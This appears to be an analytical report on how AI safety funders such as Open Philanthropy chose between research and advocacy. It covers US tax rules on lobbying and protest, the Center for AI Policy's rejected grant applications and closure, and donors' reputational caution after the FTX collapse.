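The IRS wrote the 2004 letter in reply to a public charity that wanted to correct misconceptions about these rules. The letter isn't binding, but the request suggests that some foundations were avoiding grants the law allowed. A funder that cites the lobbying rules as its reason for funding only narrowly defined research projects is more cautious than those rules require.

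### Civil disobedience

The IRS set out its position on deliberate law-breaking in *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), where it refused both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status to an antiwar group. The group mainly organised demonstrations at military sites, government offices and defence companies, and urged participants to block traffic and disrupt work.

For 501(c)(3) status, the IRS relied on trust law, under which nobody can create a charitable trust for an illegal purpose. It added that planned offences increase the burdens of government, which charities are supposed to relieve. For 501(c)(4) status, it held that illegal acts can't promote social welfare because they are contrary to the common good. Nonviolence and a worthy cause made no difference. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201924018* (2019) cites the ruling among its authorities for revoking a charity's exemption, so the position still has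 force.

The ruling applies to organisations that plan or encourage offences. The IRS (1985) explained in training material for its staff that it needn't wait for a conviction, or even establish that anyone broke the law at the demonstration. It must, however, show that the organisation itself planned and sponsored the illegal acts. A charity wouldn't automatically lose its status because one marcher ignored the stewards and sat down in the road.

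A US charity that adopted PauseAI's ban on law-breaking would stay within this rule. An organisation that planned blockades like Stop AI's as its main activity would probably qualify for neither status. A donor could still give it personal funds but could not deduct the gift. The gift might also fall outside the gift-tax exemption for 501(c)(4) groups and political committees, so a large one could use up part of the $15 million that Americans may pass on free of gift and estate tax.

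### The British rules

Charity law in England and Wales has no equivalent of the 501(h) percentages. Under the Charity Commission's guidance, a charity may campaign for a change in the law to further its charitable purposes, and may devote all its resources to this for a time. It may appeal to the public as freely as to ministers. However, political activity can't be the reason it exists, and it may never support a party or candidate. An established charity for scientific education might have more freedom to campaign for an AI law in London than in Washington. But a group founded only to win that law would struggle to register as a charity.

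### Which outside tactics the law penalises

US law places its heaviest burdens on election spending and planned law-breaking. Appeals to the public about specific legislation come next, because of the limit on grassroots lobbying. If a charity funded a campaign like ControlAI's, in which constituents message lawmakers, the spending would count towards that limit whenever the campaign sought support for a particular bill. A large campaign of this kind would need a 501(c)(4), and donors could not deduct their gifts to it.

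A charity can fund many other outside tactics without using any of its lobbying allowance. It can pay for films, advertisements and public meetings about the dangers of AI, provided they are educational and don't promote particular legislation or a candidate. It can also organise a lawful march or pay for a lawful protest outside an AI company. Demanding that the company stop training a model isn't lobbying, because the company isn't a legislature. A foundation may support all of this through a general grant to the charity. Tax law can therefore explain why a donor avoids super PACs or blockades, but it gives little reason to refuse to fund a charity that holds peaceful demonstrations at AI companies.

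## Why Open Philanthropy preferred research and talent to public campaigns

US law lets a foundation pay for much outside work, so Open Philanthropy must have had other reasons for putting most of its AI money into research and training. Its staff gave several between 2020 and 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, gave the most detailed ones in posts, and in most of them he spoke only for himself. Open Philanthropy has denied having an "institutional view" on AI. His posts are good evidence of how one influential grantmaker thought, but weaker evidence of what his colleagues would have approved.

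### Written criteria and actual grants

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excludes proposals that have little bearing on catastrophic risk or that better fit one of the funder's other AI calls. It doesn't exclude advocacy or protest.

A protest group would still have struggled to qualify. Five of the six subject areas consisted of "developing and vetting" something, such as a policy or a legal framework, and the sixth was strategic analysis. Coefficient invited proposals for research projects, training programmes and general support for organisations with a track record. It accepted other proposals but warned that they were less likely to succeed. It usually preferred initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, thought other funders should ideally support smaller requests, and discouraged new organisations with broad aims. A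 volunteer group seeking $50,000 for marches would not have met most of these criteria, whether or not Coefficient objected to protest.

A writer suggested that Open Philanthropy couldn't, for political reasons, fund AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, because one of the camp's leaders had taken public stances. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which funds efforts to bring people into the field, replied that the leadership's involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in the decision to turn the camp down, and that such involvement was quite unlikely, on its own, to be a significant factor in funding any talent programme. The writer agreed to correct the text. The reply is reassuring for organisers of training courses who also protest, but it leaves open whether Open Philanthropy would have funded a protest.

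Open Philanthropy did pay for advocacy. Its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records $3 million over two years for a "nonprofit advocacy organization". *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records the same amount for a sister group that combines issue promotion with policy research and education. According to Impala, a database of non-profits, Americans for Responsible Innovation received its 2024 funding from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4).

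Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* lists a further $552,500 for a think tank's "policy research and advocacy". Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* page lists another $423,500 for the same purpose in July 2024, as an "exit grant", a last payment to a group the funder is about to stop supporting. None of these recipients is a protest group. The grants show that the funder was willing to pay professionals to make a case to policymakers, and much of that work is inside work.

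In late 2024 Muehlhauser explained why most of the money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge rather than to advocating for specific measures. He said staff were unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them.

### Uncertainty about which policies would help

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser asked whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this kind of doubt "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder doesn't know whether a policy would do good or harm.

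He illustrated expected value with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The grant is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 per unit. If half of the 60% is actually a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), or $100,000 per unit, and the funder can probably find a better use for the money.

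By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. He reported very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. He suggested that people build skills and credibility for a later period when a few governments and companies would make the most important decisions. A fellowship programme suits this plan better than a campaign for one particular law, because its graduates remain useful whichever policy turns out to be right.

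Waiting can also reduce the policy's value. In the same example, if research were certain to reveal whether the policy was good, the funder could pay only in the good case and expect 40 units instead of 10. Waiting would then be better unless the delay destroyed more than three-quarters of the policy's value. If research had only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, waiting would be worth 16 units before subtracting the loss from delay, and acting at once would be better if the delay destroyed more than three-eighths of the value.

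Muehlhauser's experience suggests that the odds were closer to the lower figure. He warned in 2021 that several people, including himself, had tried for years to work out which goals to pursue and had made little progress. One reader, who had seen few scenario exercises or even lists of plausible goals, replied that hardly anyone had tried properly. Muehlhauser also guessed that the decisive period was most likely to begin between 2025 and 2060. If it began early in that range, people who began building careers in 2021 would have had little time to do so.

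Muehlhauser's position had shifted by 2023. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* (2023), he wrote that "much has changed" and listed measures that he thought would, on balance, reduce existential risk, including licences for developing frontier models and for assembling large clusters of chips, independent safety testing, and ways to shut down training runs quickly. He warned that any of them might still prove harmful and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked them out in enough detail for immediate use. From then on, his doubts were a better argument for paying people to draft rules than for more research on whether to have them. In late 2024 he wrote that frontier AI companies needed substantial regulatory guardrails.

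Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in October 2023 that he would have the world pause AI development if the decision were his alone, but that he was less certain a partial pause would be good. He saw more promise in responsible scaling policies, under which a company commits in advance to the safeguards it will need before its models become more dangerous. He regarded these policies as a compromise that people with different views of the risk could support. A funder who shared his view could want a global pause but decline to fund a campaign that seemed likely to win only a partial one.

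Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that a "tentative" attitude to most AI governance policies was out of date. He thought it would clearly help if developers had to consult someone else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. His group estimated that its own, fairly strict proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. His argument is strong for modest requirements like this, which a legislature could loosen if they worked badly. It applies less easily to a halt in training, where much depends on whether other countries stop too.

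### Bad laws and party politics

A public campaign can also do harm by succeeding too early. It might lead to a badly designed law that is difficult to replace, or persuade one party that AI safety is the other party's cause.

Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), called attempts to frame safety in partisan terms a mistake, because support from both parties is crucial in the American system. They added that they were often sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. Muehlhauser acknowledged in late 2024 that most people in AI governance were left of centre and had similarly left-leaning contacts. This gives a funder some reason to be careful, since a campaign run by such people could look partisan even if its demands were not.

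Green-Lowe accepted that polarisation was a real concern but thought advocates could manage it. They could seek sponsors and hire staff from both parties, and learn to avoid comparisons with climate change and Covid. In his experience, about four hours of training per person was enough, though he gave no data for this estimate. Training a lobbying group's ten employees is also much easier than training thousands of volunteers who speak to reporters at marches. The risk of polarisation is therefore a stronger argument against mass campaigns than against professional lobbying.

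Green-Lowe also rejected the idea that quiet preparation would avoid opposition. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI employed a combined 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and he argued that at least one would surely notice an AI safety bill during the months it takes to pass. One reader objected that outside lobbyists usually serve many clients, and that several from one firm had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group. This makes the figure a weaker measure of hostility, but Green-Lowe only needed to show that the companies would notice such a bill.

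Some strategists worried that a defeat would make later attempts harder. If even California refused to pass a modest safety bill, legislators elsewhere might conclude that the case for one was weak. California's governor vetoed such a bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but this defeat didn't prevent a later success. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later, which Berger and Oehlsen had cited as the kind of proposal they found valuable.

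### Quiet work and political will

Muehlhauser began his 2020 account with a success from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union came apart in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. The task force produced a report by Ash Carter and others on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for Carter and his co-authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year, the senators introduced a bill that Carter helped to draft. The resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013.

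Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk from technology. It is also a nearly ideal example of inside work, since a study, a meeting and two persuaded senators led to a law. But no large American industry stood to lose money when the government helped to dismantle Soviet missiles, whereas AI companies stand to lose money and control from regulation. Green-Lowe thought a good report would rarely overcome their resistance without political pressure.

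He expressed this as a formula, in which the expected value of work on AI governance is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the field's ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing. A 10% increase in either raises the total by 10%, so a funder should improve whichever costs less to raise by that much. That will often be the one that has received less money. The formula also covers Muehlhauser's earlier worry, because if the policy is harmful, Q is negative and stronger advocacy does more damage.

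In 2025 Muehlhauser came closer to Green-Lowe's diagnosis, calling a lack of political will the greatest barrier to action that would reduce the risk. He also wanted people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to make their arguments loudly and repeatedly. But he still thought public argument was only a small part of the work needed. He wrote that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of sight. His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, companies' scaling policies, export controls on chips and some technical research.

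These examples are real achievements, but they are weak evidence about which tactic gives better value. Funders had put far more money and people into inside work, so it would probably have produced most of the successes even if outside work did more good per dollar. Muehlhauser himself noted that public writing on AI risk had influenced many of the people involved years earlier.

He also doubted that public argument could achieve much while the evidence was so unclear, AI had automated so little of the economy and AI failures had caused so few deaths. If political will comes mainly from events such as widespread automation or deadly AI failures, a funder can reasonably spend its money preparing good policies and training people for when they occur. But if campaigns can also create political will, Muehlhauser's diagnosis is a strong reason to fund them. His posts largely leave open whether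 campaigns can do this, which matters more to the choice between tactics than his list of past successes does.

Green-Lowe estimated in May 2025 that a bill with overwhelming support might lead to working regulations by October 2027. Building that support first could take three years, which would delay any change in companies' behaviour until about 2030. On this estimate, a funder who waits for a crisis before paying for advocacy would not see rules until at least two years after it, unless Congress acted unusually fast.

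### Comparative advantage and too few applicants

Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that many useful activities were impossible for Open Philanthropy or didn't suit its strengths. When it turned down a project, it often thought that the work was good but someone else should fund it. Its staff advised more than 20 other donors. Some groups had more impact without Good Ventures' money, for example because a group might want to avoid a funder with links to particular AI companies. Concern for the reputation of Open Philanthropy's own donors also limited what its staff could recommend.

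A division of labour like this works only if someone else does the remaining work. Open Philanthropy directed most of the field's money, and outside donors turned down most of its recommendations on catastrophic risks. A type of campaign that didn't suit its largest donor could therefore go unfunded even if everyone involved thought it worthwhile. One reader asked for more openness about what Good Ventures wouldn't fund, so that people who cared about a neglected area could decide to earn money and fund it themselves. This openness would be a small burden on the funder, though it might embarrass a donor.

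Muehlhauser's team had also struggled since about 2015 to find enough strong AI governance projects to spend money as fast as it wanted. In late 2024 he said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for policy groups on the political right, but that years of searching had turned up only a few that met the team's standard. A critic replied that the team didn't meet most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices.

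Green-Lowe thought that short grants caused much of the shortage of advocates. Experienced lobbyists often have families and mortgages, so they won't join a group with only six or twelve months of funding. His own group took all of 2024 to hire ten people, one or two at a time, because its budget was small and uncertain. He proposed multi-year commitments and professional recruiters, who charge about 20% of a new employee's salary. These proposals would help lobbying groups more than protest groups, which depend on volunteers.

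The funder has overcome similar shortages elsewhere. Coefficient Giving wrote in its March 2026 letter that many of its best grants had been possible only after staff recruited a founder or effectively incubated an organisation. This takes far more staff time per dollar at first, so Coefficient can't do it for every promising idea. But if it builds new research organisations and waits for advocacy groups to apply, it will see more good proposals for research than for advocacy.

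### Campaigns in Open Philanthropy's other causes

Open Philanthropy was much less cautious about advocacy on housing. By the early 2010s many academics believed that zoning rules raised the cost of homes, but almost no organisers were pressing politicians about it. Alexander Berger, who then ran its US policy grants, made small grants to the early YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding. The grants supported two California advocacy groups and the first YIMBYtown conference, and were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's largest funder. Coefficient Giving credits its grantees with leading reforms in New York and California that it expects to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes.

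In farm animal welfare, Open Philanthropy funded pressure on companies, recommending about $3.3 million over two years for Sinergia Animal's corporate campaigns in Southeast Asia and Latin America. Corporate campaigners typically ask a food company to adopt a welfare standard and may criticise it publicly if it refuses. Their methods range from private negotiation to pickets, so the grant alone doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy paid for confrontation. Coefficient says its work has improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, largely through companies' commitments.

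Open Philanthropy sometimes chose advocacy because research was already plentiful. Its early overview, *U.S. Policy*, says it looked for advocacy to fund in macroeconomic policy because the field was "very crowded with academics" but neglected by advocates. Green-Lowe later used almost the same reasoning about AI governance. The overview also says Open Philanthropy chose criminal justice reform because interest from both progressives and conservatives created an unusual political opportunity.

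Open Philanthropy had no general objection to advocacy, or even to pressuring companies. The best explanation for the difference is that it knew what it wanted in housing and animal welfare. Academics largely agreed that cities should allow more homes, and few people who care about hens doubt that they are better off outside cages. Until 2023, Muehlhauser couldn't name a dozen AI policies that he even tentatively favoured. Housing campaigners could also try a reform in one city or state and learn from it. Many AI measures, such as export controls, need national or international action, although California has shown that states can regulate AI developers.

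The same comparison weakens the arguments from comparative advantage and scarce applicants. The YIMBY movement was tiny when Open Philanthropy found it, and small grants helped it grow. Once Muehlhauser had a list of policies he favoured, and Green-Lowe had estimated about three governance researchers for every advocate, AI looked more like the macroeconomic case. Open Philanthropy's reasons for holding back were strongest before 2023. Its grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation suggest that it adjusted somewhat. Donors' reputations and their shares in AI companies may also help explain why it didn't go further.

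### Coefficient's approach in 2026

By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen listed broad public awareness of AI's risks and good journalism among the work they found valuable. Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant* page reproduces part of a capacity-building call for proposals that also covers projects contributing to public discussion of AI. A documentary or a magazine could fit that description more easily than a petition or a march.

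Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over American AI policy grants from Muehlhauser, whose team now concentrates on AI governance and international policy. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported early on. He wrote that philanthropy should help build capable institutions, so that carefully tested proposals are ready when needed and knowledgeable people can argue over them. His experience and stated plans suggest more inside work, though he has had little time to make grants.

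Coefficient's public lists are incomplete, so they don't show the full amount it gave to advocacy in 2025 and 2026. Its staff now spend more time looking for gaps themselves and less on the AI governance call, which closed with no reopening date. A campaign group that fits none of the remaining calls therefore depends more than before on Coefficient's staff already knowing about it.

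## How grantmakers judged one lobbying group, the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI. It applied to the five largest institutional funders of AI safety, and only the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it money. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, published several of the rejection letters in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series in which he also explained why he thought funders favoured research.

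### What CAIP did in Washington

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, according to its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. Jaan Tallinn was the largest donor to Lightspeed's 2023 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), so his money probably helped start CAIP as well as sustain it later.

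Much of the founding team soon left, including the chief executive, Thomas Larsen, in spring 2024. Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, hired former aides to Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The staff didn't reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

CAIP did mostly inside work. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices and ran briefings and social events for their staff. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, an essay by a former employee, cites Green-Lowe's estimate that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which one half-hour meeting could double. CAIP also wrote a model bill, under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI systems and a small government office could block a release if the audit was inadequate. It had only begun to organise the public. In February 2025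 it brought student teams from 14 universities to demonstrate AI's dangers to congressional staff, and it hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft AI bills. None of the bills passed, but that Congress passed unusually few laws on any subject. He didn't name the offices, because that would have broken Washington's confidentiality norms. Funders therefore had to take his best evidence of influence largely on trust.

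### From easy money to closure

In 2024 several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed about 80 hours to find each new employee and about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year, so he hired as fast as he could. By 2025 the team cost at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half.

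The Long-Term Future Fund had already turned CAIP down in March 2024, explaining in a standard letter that it had too many applications to give feedback. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, supports that explanation. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020, and its managers worked part-time.

Later in 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed $288,000 for CAIP, about two months of its 2025 budget. The same round gave $1,621,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another group that lobbies in Washington. Open Philanthropy, Longview and Macroscopic all declined to fund CAIP the following year.

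Green-Lowe also listed Manifund among the funders that had refused. A Manifund staff member replied that they hadn't spoken with CAIP before, and offered to pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP could raise that much on the site. Because Manifund is a charity, it could send only a limited amount to 501(c)(4) groups, so the staff member was unsure whether it could pass on $400,000, the most CAIP wanted.

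By early May 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had about $150,000, enough to cover a little over one month's costs. A public appeal brought in some individual gifts, including one of $10,000, but far less than CAIP needed. CAIP later announced that it had laid off most of its staff and would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart.

### The reasons in the letters

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation. In its letter, it praised CAIP's policy ideas but concluded that the group's counterfactual impact fell short of an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It said donors to such groups were scarce because of the groups' tax treatment and "heightened sensitivities", and that several other groups were doing great work but there wasn't enough money for all of them. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying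 record better than the staff had first thought, but still not strong enough.

Green-Lowe found this vague, and asked what score an "imperfect match" between a group's strengths and its activities would earn. The letter partly explained the phrase. It listed CAIP's strengths as drafting policy, educating policymakers and early grassroots organising, all of which an ordinary charity could do. It raised doubts about CAIP's lobbying, the main reason to accept the higher cost of a 501(c)(4). Green-Lowe estimated that a charity could do about 40% of CAIP's work, and he was setting one up, but the tax authorities hadn't yet approved it. The letter still didn't specify how much lobbying success would have been enough.

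Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work, but that Longview had found too many promising opportunities in AI policy for its donors to fund them all. Macroscopic said only that it had consulted advisers and decided against a grant. Like Longview, one of the recommenders who advise the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors on grants said there were too many excellent policy groups to fund. Some other recommenders thought rival groups had done more to cause "counterfactual policy changes", but didn't name the changes.

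At least one major donor told Green-Lowe that it tried to measure a group's counterfactual impact by estimating how much good the group's favoured laws would do if they passed, then asking how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good. If a strict law would do 100 units of good and a modest one 5, raising the strict law's chances from 0.1% to 0.2% produces 0.1 units on average, twice as much as raising the modest law's chances from 20% to 21%. But raising the strict law's chances by only 0.02 percentage points produces 0.02 units, less than the modest law's 0.05. No funder can measure differences that small, so it relies heavily on its general impression of the group's political skill.

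### Who the grantmakers were

Green-Lowe suspected that funders' staff preferred research because most of them had been researchers. He checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of people who worked on AI safety grants at the five funders. He counted people as experts in political advocacy if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a job that involved persuading others to adopt a position. One person clearly qualified, five were close calls and ten had about a year's incidental experience. He weighted these groups at 100%, 50% and 15%, which gave the equivalent of five advocates. He also counted 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds as researchers, and counted the five close calls and three people with incidental political experience as half a researcher each, for a total of 19.

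These weights are his own, and other choices change the ratio a good deal.

| Counting rule | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Ignore incidental political experience | 19 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Count close calls fully as advocates | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Count only the clear cases | 15 | 1 | 15 |

Researchers outnumber advocates under every rule, though he counted recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. The borderline cases also included jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled.

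A grantmaking team like this could favour research without any rule against advocacy. A former researcher can read an applicant's paper and form an opinion of it in an afternoon, but may not know whether three meetings with a committee's lawyer show influence or just politeness. As Green-Lowe acknowledged, congressional offices often meet groups they don't intend to help, because a refusal might offend. A careful grantmaker will discount claims they can't assess, and lobbying groups make more such claims than research groups do. Friendships may add to the effect. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that its staff sometimes found it difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

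Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. He noticed that the ratio among grantmakers was close to this, and thought it might explain the ratio in the field. But the two ratios could also be similar because most people who care about AI risk come from research, so funders and grantees both hire mainly researchers.

The five funders' decisions offer a little more evidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Green-Lowe rated above average in political expertise, was the only one that supported CAIP. Tallinn, who provided the money, also openly favours legal restrictions on AI, which could explain the support. But one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had worked at CAIP until February 2024 and still considered political advocacy in general unpromising. People who know lobbying well may also be harder to impress.

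Most of the funders consulted people in Washington at least occasionally. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted to "mainly deferring" to such people. Green-Lowe complained that many of them were junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, and that grantmakers could ignore their advice without recording why. His evidence for this came from private conversations. In April 2025, shortly after rejecting CAIP, Open Philanthropy hired someone he considered a real political expert.

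### The dispute over scoring

Green-Lowe also complained that nobody on these teams seemed to have made grants at a conventional foundation. He thought they had therefore missed a standard method, the written scoring rubric. For five years he had helped run funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A housing project could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualitative parts, and the organisers published the results.

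For advocacy groups, he suggested counting meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage, endorsements in official press releases and edits to bills, with more credit for important edits. Without fixed weights, he argued, grantmakers can unknowingly demand more proof for unfamiliar kinds of work. Grantmakers also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. A malaria charity can count infections, but a funder of AI governance may never find out whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

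The funders did have some criteria. Open Philanthropy published six for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it assessed applications "holistically". Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, which had recently risen to 2.9. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders state how much good they expect from each additional dollar to each group, and a computer program uses their answers to calculate the grants. So Green-Lowe was right that applicants couldn't see how funders arrived at their scores, but some funders used numbers extensively.

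One grantmaker objected that a target for meetings would encourage groups to arrange hundreds of useless meetings with unimportant staff. Green-Lowe answered that a good rubric could also score the quality of meetings, and that funders could overrule the total score if they wrote down why. He argued that restaurants don't sweep their floors just to fool the inspector, and that clean floors do make food safer. This comparison makes lobbying look easier to measure than it is, because a clean floor is a large part of what an inspector wants, while a meeting is useful only if it eventually changes a law or a company's behaviour. Quality is also hard to score when the group can't reveal which office accepted its advice.

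A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that he didn't think any "single functional fund in the world" had formal criteria. Green-Lowe easily found several foundations that did. The manager also said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. This is a better argument, because a shared rubric would remove some of that variety. Green-Lowe proposed that each grantmaker publish their own rubric instead.

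The manager who had worked at CAIP once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. By 2025 he had concluded that these effects were so hard to estimate correctly that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thought even a rough order of magnitude would help.

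He estimated that Open Philanthropy could pay for good rubrics with $600,000 a year, about half a percent of its AI governance grants. Grantmakers' time may be a harder constraint than money. One of Coefficient Giving's AI teams expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to its hiring post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. At that rate, one person would grant the equivalent of CAIP's annual budget in less than three weeks. Writing a detailed explanation to every rejected applicant would take time from other grants, though publishing a rubric would take less.

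### Whether the funders misjudged CAIP

Green-Lowe sent the five funders drafts of his criticisms a week before publishing them. Several sent factual corrections, but he thought none answered his main points. One grant manager warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit the politically experienced staff he wanted.

Readers offered simpler explanations for the rejections. One argued that when every major funder has passed on a well-known group, there is usually a reason, and funders have strong incentives not to publish it. The funders may have heard that the group offended people or got in the way of better groups. This is a sensible rule for a small donor, but it assumes the funders reached their views independently, and several may have asked the same few people in Washington. Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted such criticisms if anyone had told him about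 them.

Larsen's departure is another possible explanation. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed before superintelligence arrived. Green-Lowe later blamed funders for relying far too heavily on this. The timing supports this explanation only loosely, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended its grant after Larsen had left.

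The former employee who wrote the closure essay at first believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. People who knew the funders said that CAIP's own failings had mattered more, and the author moved toward their view. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and its staff disagreed about strategy. The author still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. The admission of CAIP's failings deserves some weight because the author had good reason to defend the group, though it rests partly on what unnamed people said.

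Apart Research, a research organisation, also complained of limited engagement from Open Philanthropy, so poor feedback wasn't limited to advocates. CAIP's case alone can't show whether funders were prejudiced against lobbying or had a low opinion of one lobbying group. A better test would compare research and advocacy proposals of similar quality, including rejected ones, which funders don't publish. Open Philanthropy's letter does establish that it held 501(c)(4) groups to a higher standard, whatever it thought of CAIP.

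Open Philanthropy had also funded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI's present harms as well as its catastrophic risks and supports more moderate bills. CAIP, by contrast, spoke openly about human extinction and wanted mandatory rules. Open Philanthropy didn't give this difference as a reason, and its letter praised CAIP's policy thinking. But even if every funder judged CAIP fairly, their separate decisions removed an unusual kind of lobbying from Washington. According to the closure essay, no other known advocacy group was still developing a detailed bill on that scale.

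## Reputational risk and donor caution after the FTX collapse

When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, it cited both the tax treatment of 501(c)(4) groups and "heightened sensitivities" around them. The damage that a grantee's conduct can do to a donor, and through the donor to every other group it supports, is much harder to estimate than the tax cost of a grant. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 gave AI safety funders a reason to take that damage more seriously, and critics have since argued that the largest of them became too cautious.

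### How one grant can cost the others

Dustin Moskovitz described a small case of reputational risk in the comments on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion from June 2024. He wrote that many people in San Francisco disliked him and Cari Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. The only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this helped only a little.

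A donor who expects such episodes will fund a project only if

V − A > q × L

Here V is the good the project is expected to do, A is the good the same money would do elsewhere, q is the chance that the grantee's conduct causes a scandal, and L is the good a scandal would destroy across the donor's other grants.

Suppose a donor gives away $400 million a year and normally achieves 100 units of good per $1 million, or 40,000 units in total. A protest group asks for $200,000, which would do 30 units of good instead of the usual 20. Funding the group carries a 2% chance of a scandal that would make the donor's other grants 2% less effective that year, a loss of about 800 units. The grant would add 10 units but carry an expected loss of 16, so the donor declines it, even though the group would do 50% more good with the money than the average grantee.

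| Grant | Extra good (V − A) | Expected damage (q × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 from a donor who gives $400 million a year | 10 | 16 | Decline |
| $2 million from the same donor | 100 | 16 | Fund |
| $200,000 from a donor who gives $4 million a year | 10 | 0.16 | Fund |

The expected damage doesn't shrink with the grant, so a large donor has the most reason to avoid projects that are small and unusual, as most protest groups are. The decision also depends on differences in risk that nobody can measure. In the first row, the donor should fund the group if the chance of a scandal is 1% and decline if it is 2%. A grantmaker who can't tell these apart may propose only projects that are plainly safe.

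Regranting would not remove the problem. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker so he could disclaim its choices. Colleagues told him critics would hold him responsible anyway, and he came to agree.

The option in the third row is to leave risky groups to smaller donors. This helps if people blame whoever paid, but less if they blame everyone in the field. Many AI safety donors belong to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible. One reader of the thread noted that journalists described Lighthaven, a conference venue, as part of that movement even though Open Philanthropy didn't fund it. The reader also thought other donors might take less care. Moskovitz replied that spreading projects across funders reduces some of the risks, some of the time.

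### Grants lost and money reclaimed

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had quickly become a major funder of work on AI and other catastrophic risks. When FTX failed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. Some groups that had counted on a year's funding had none. Others stopped spending FTX grants they had already received.

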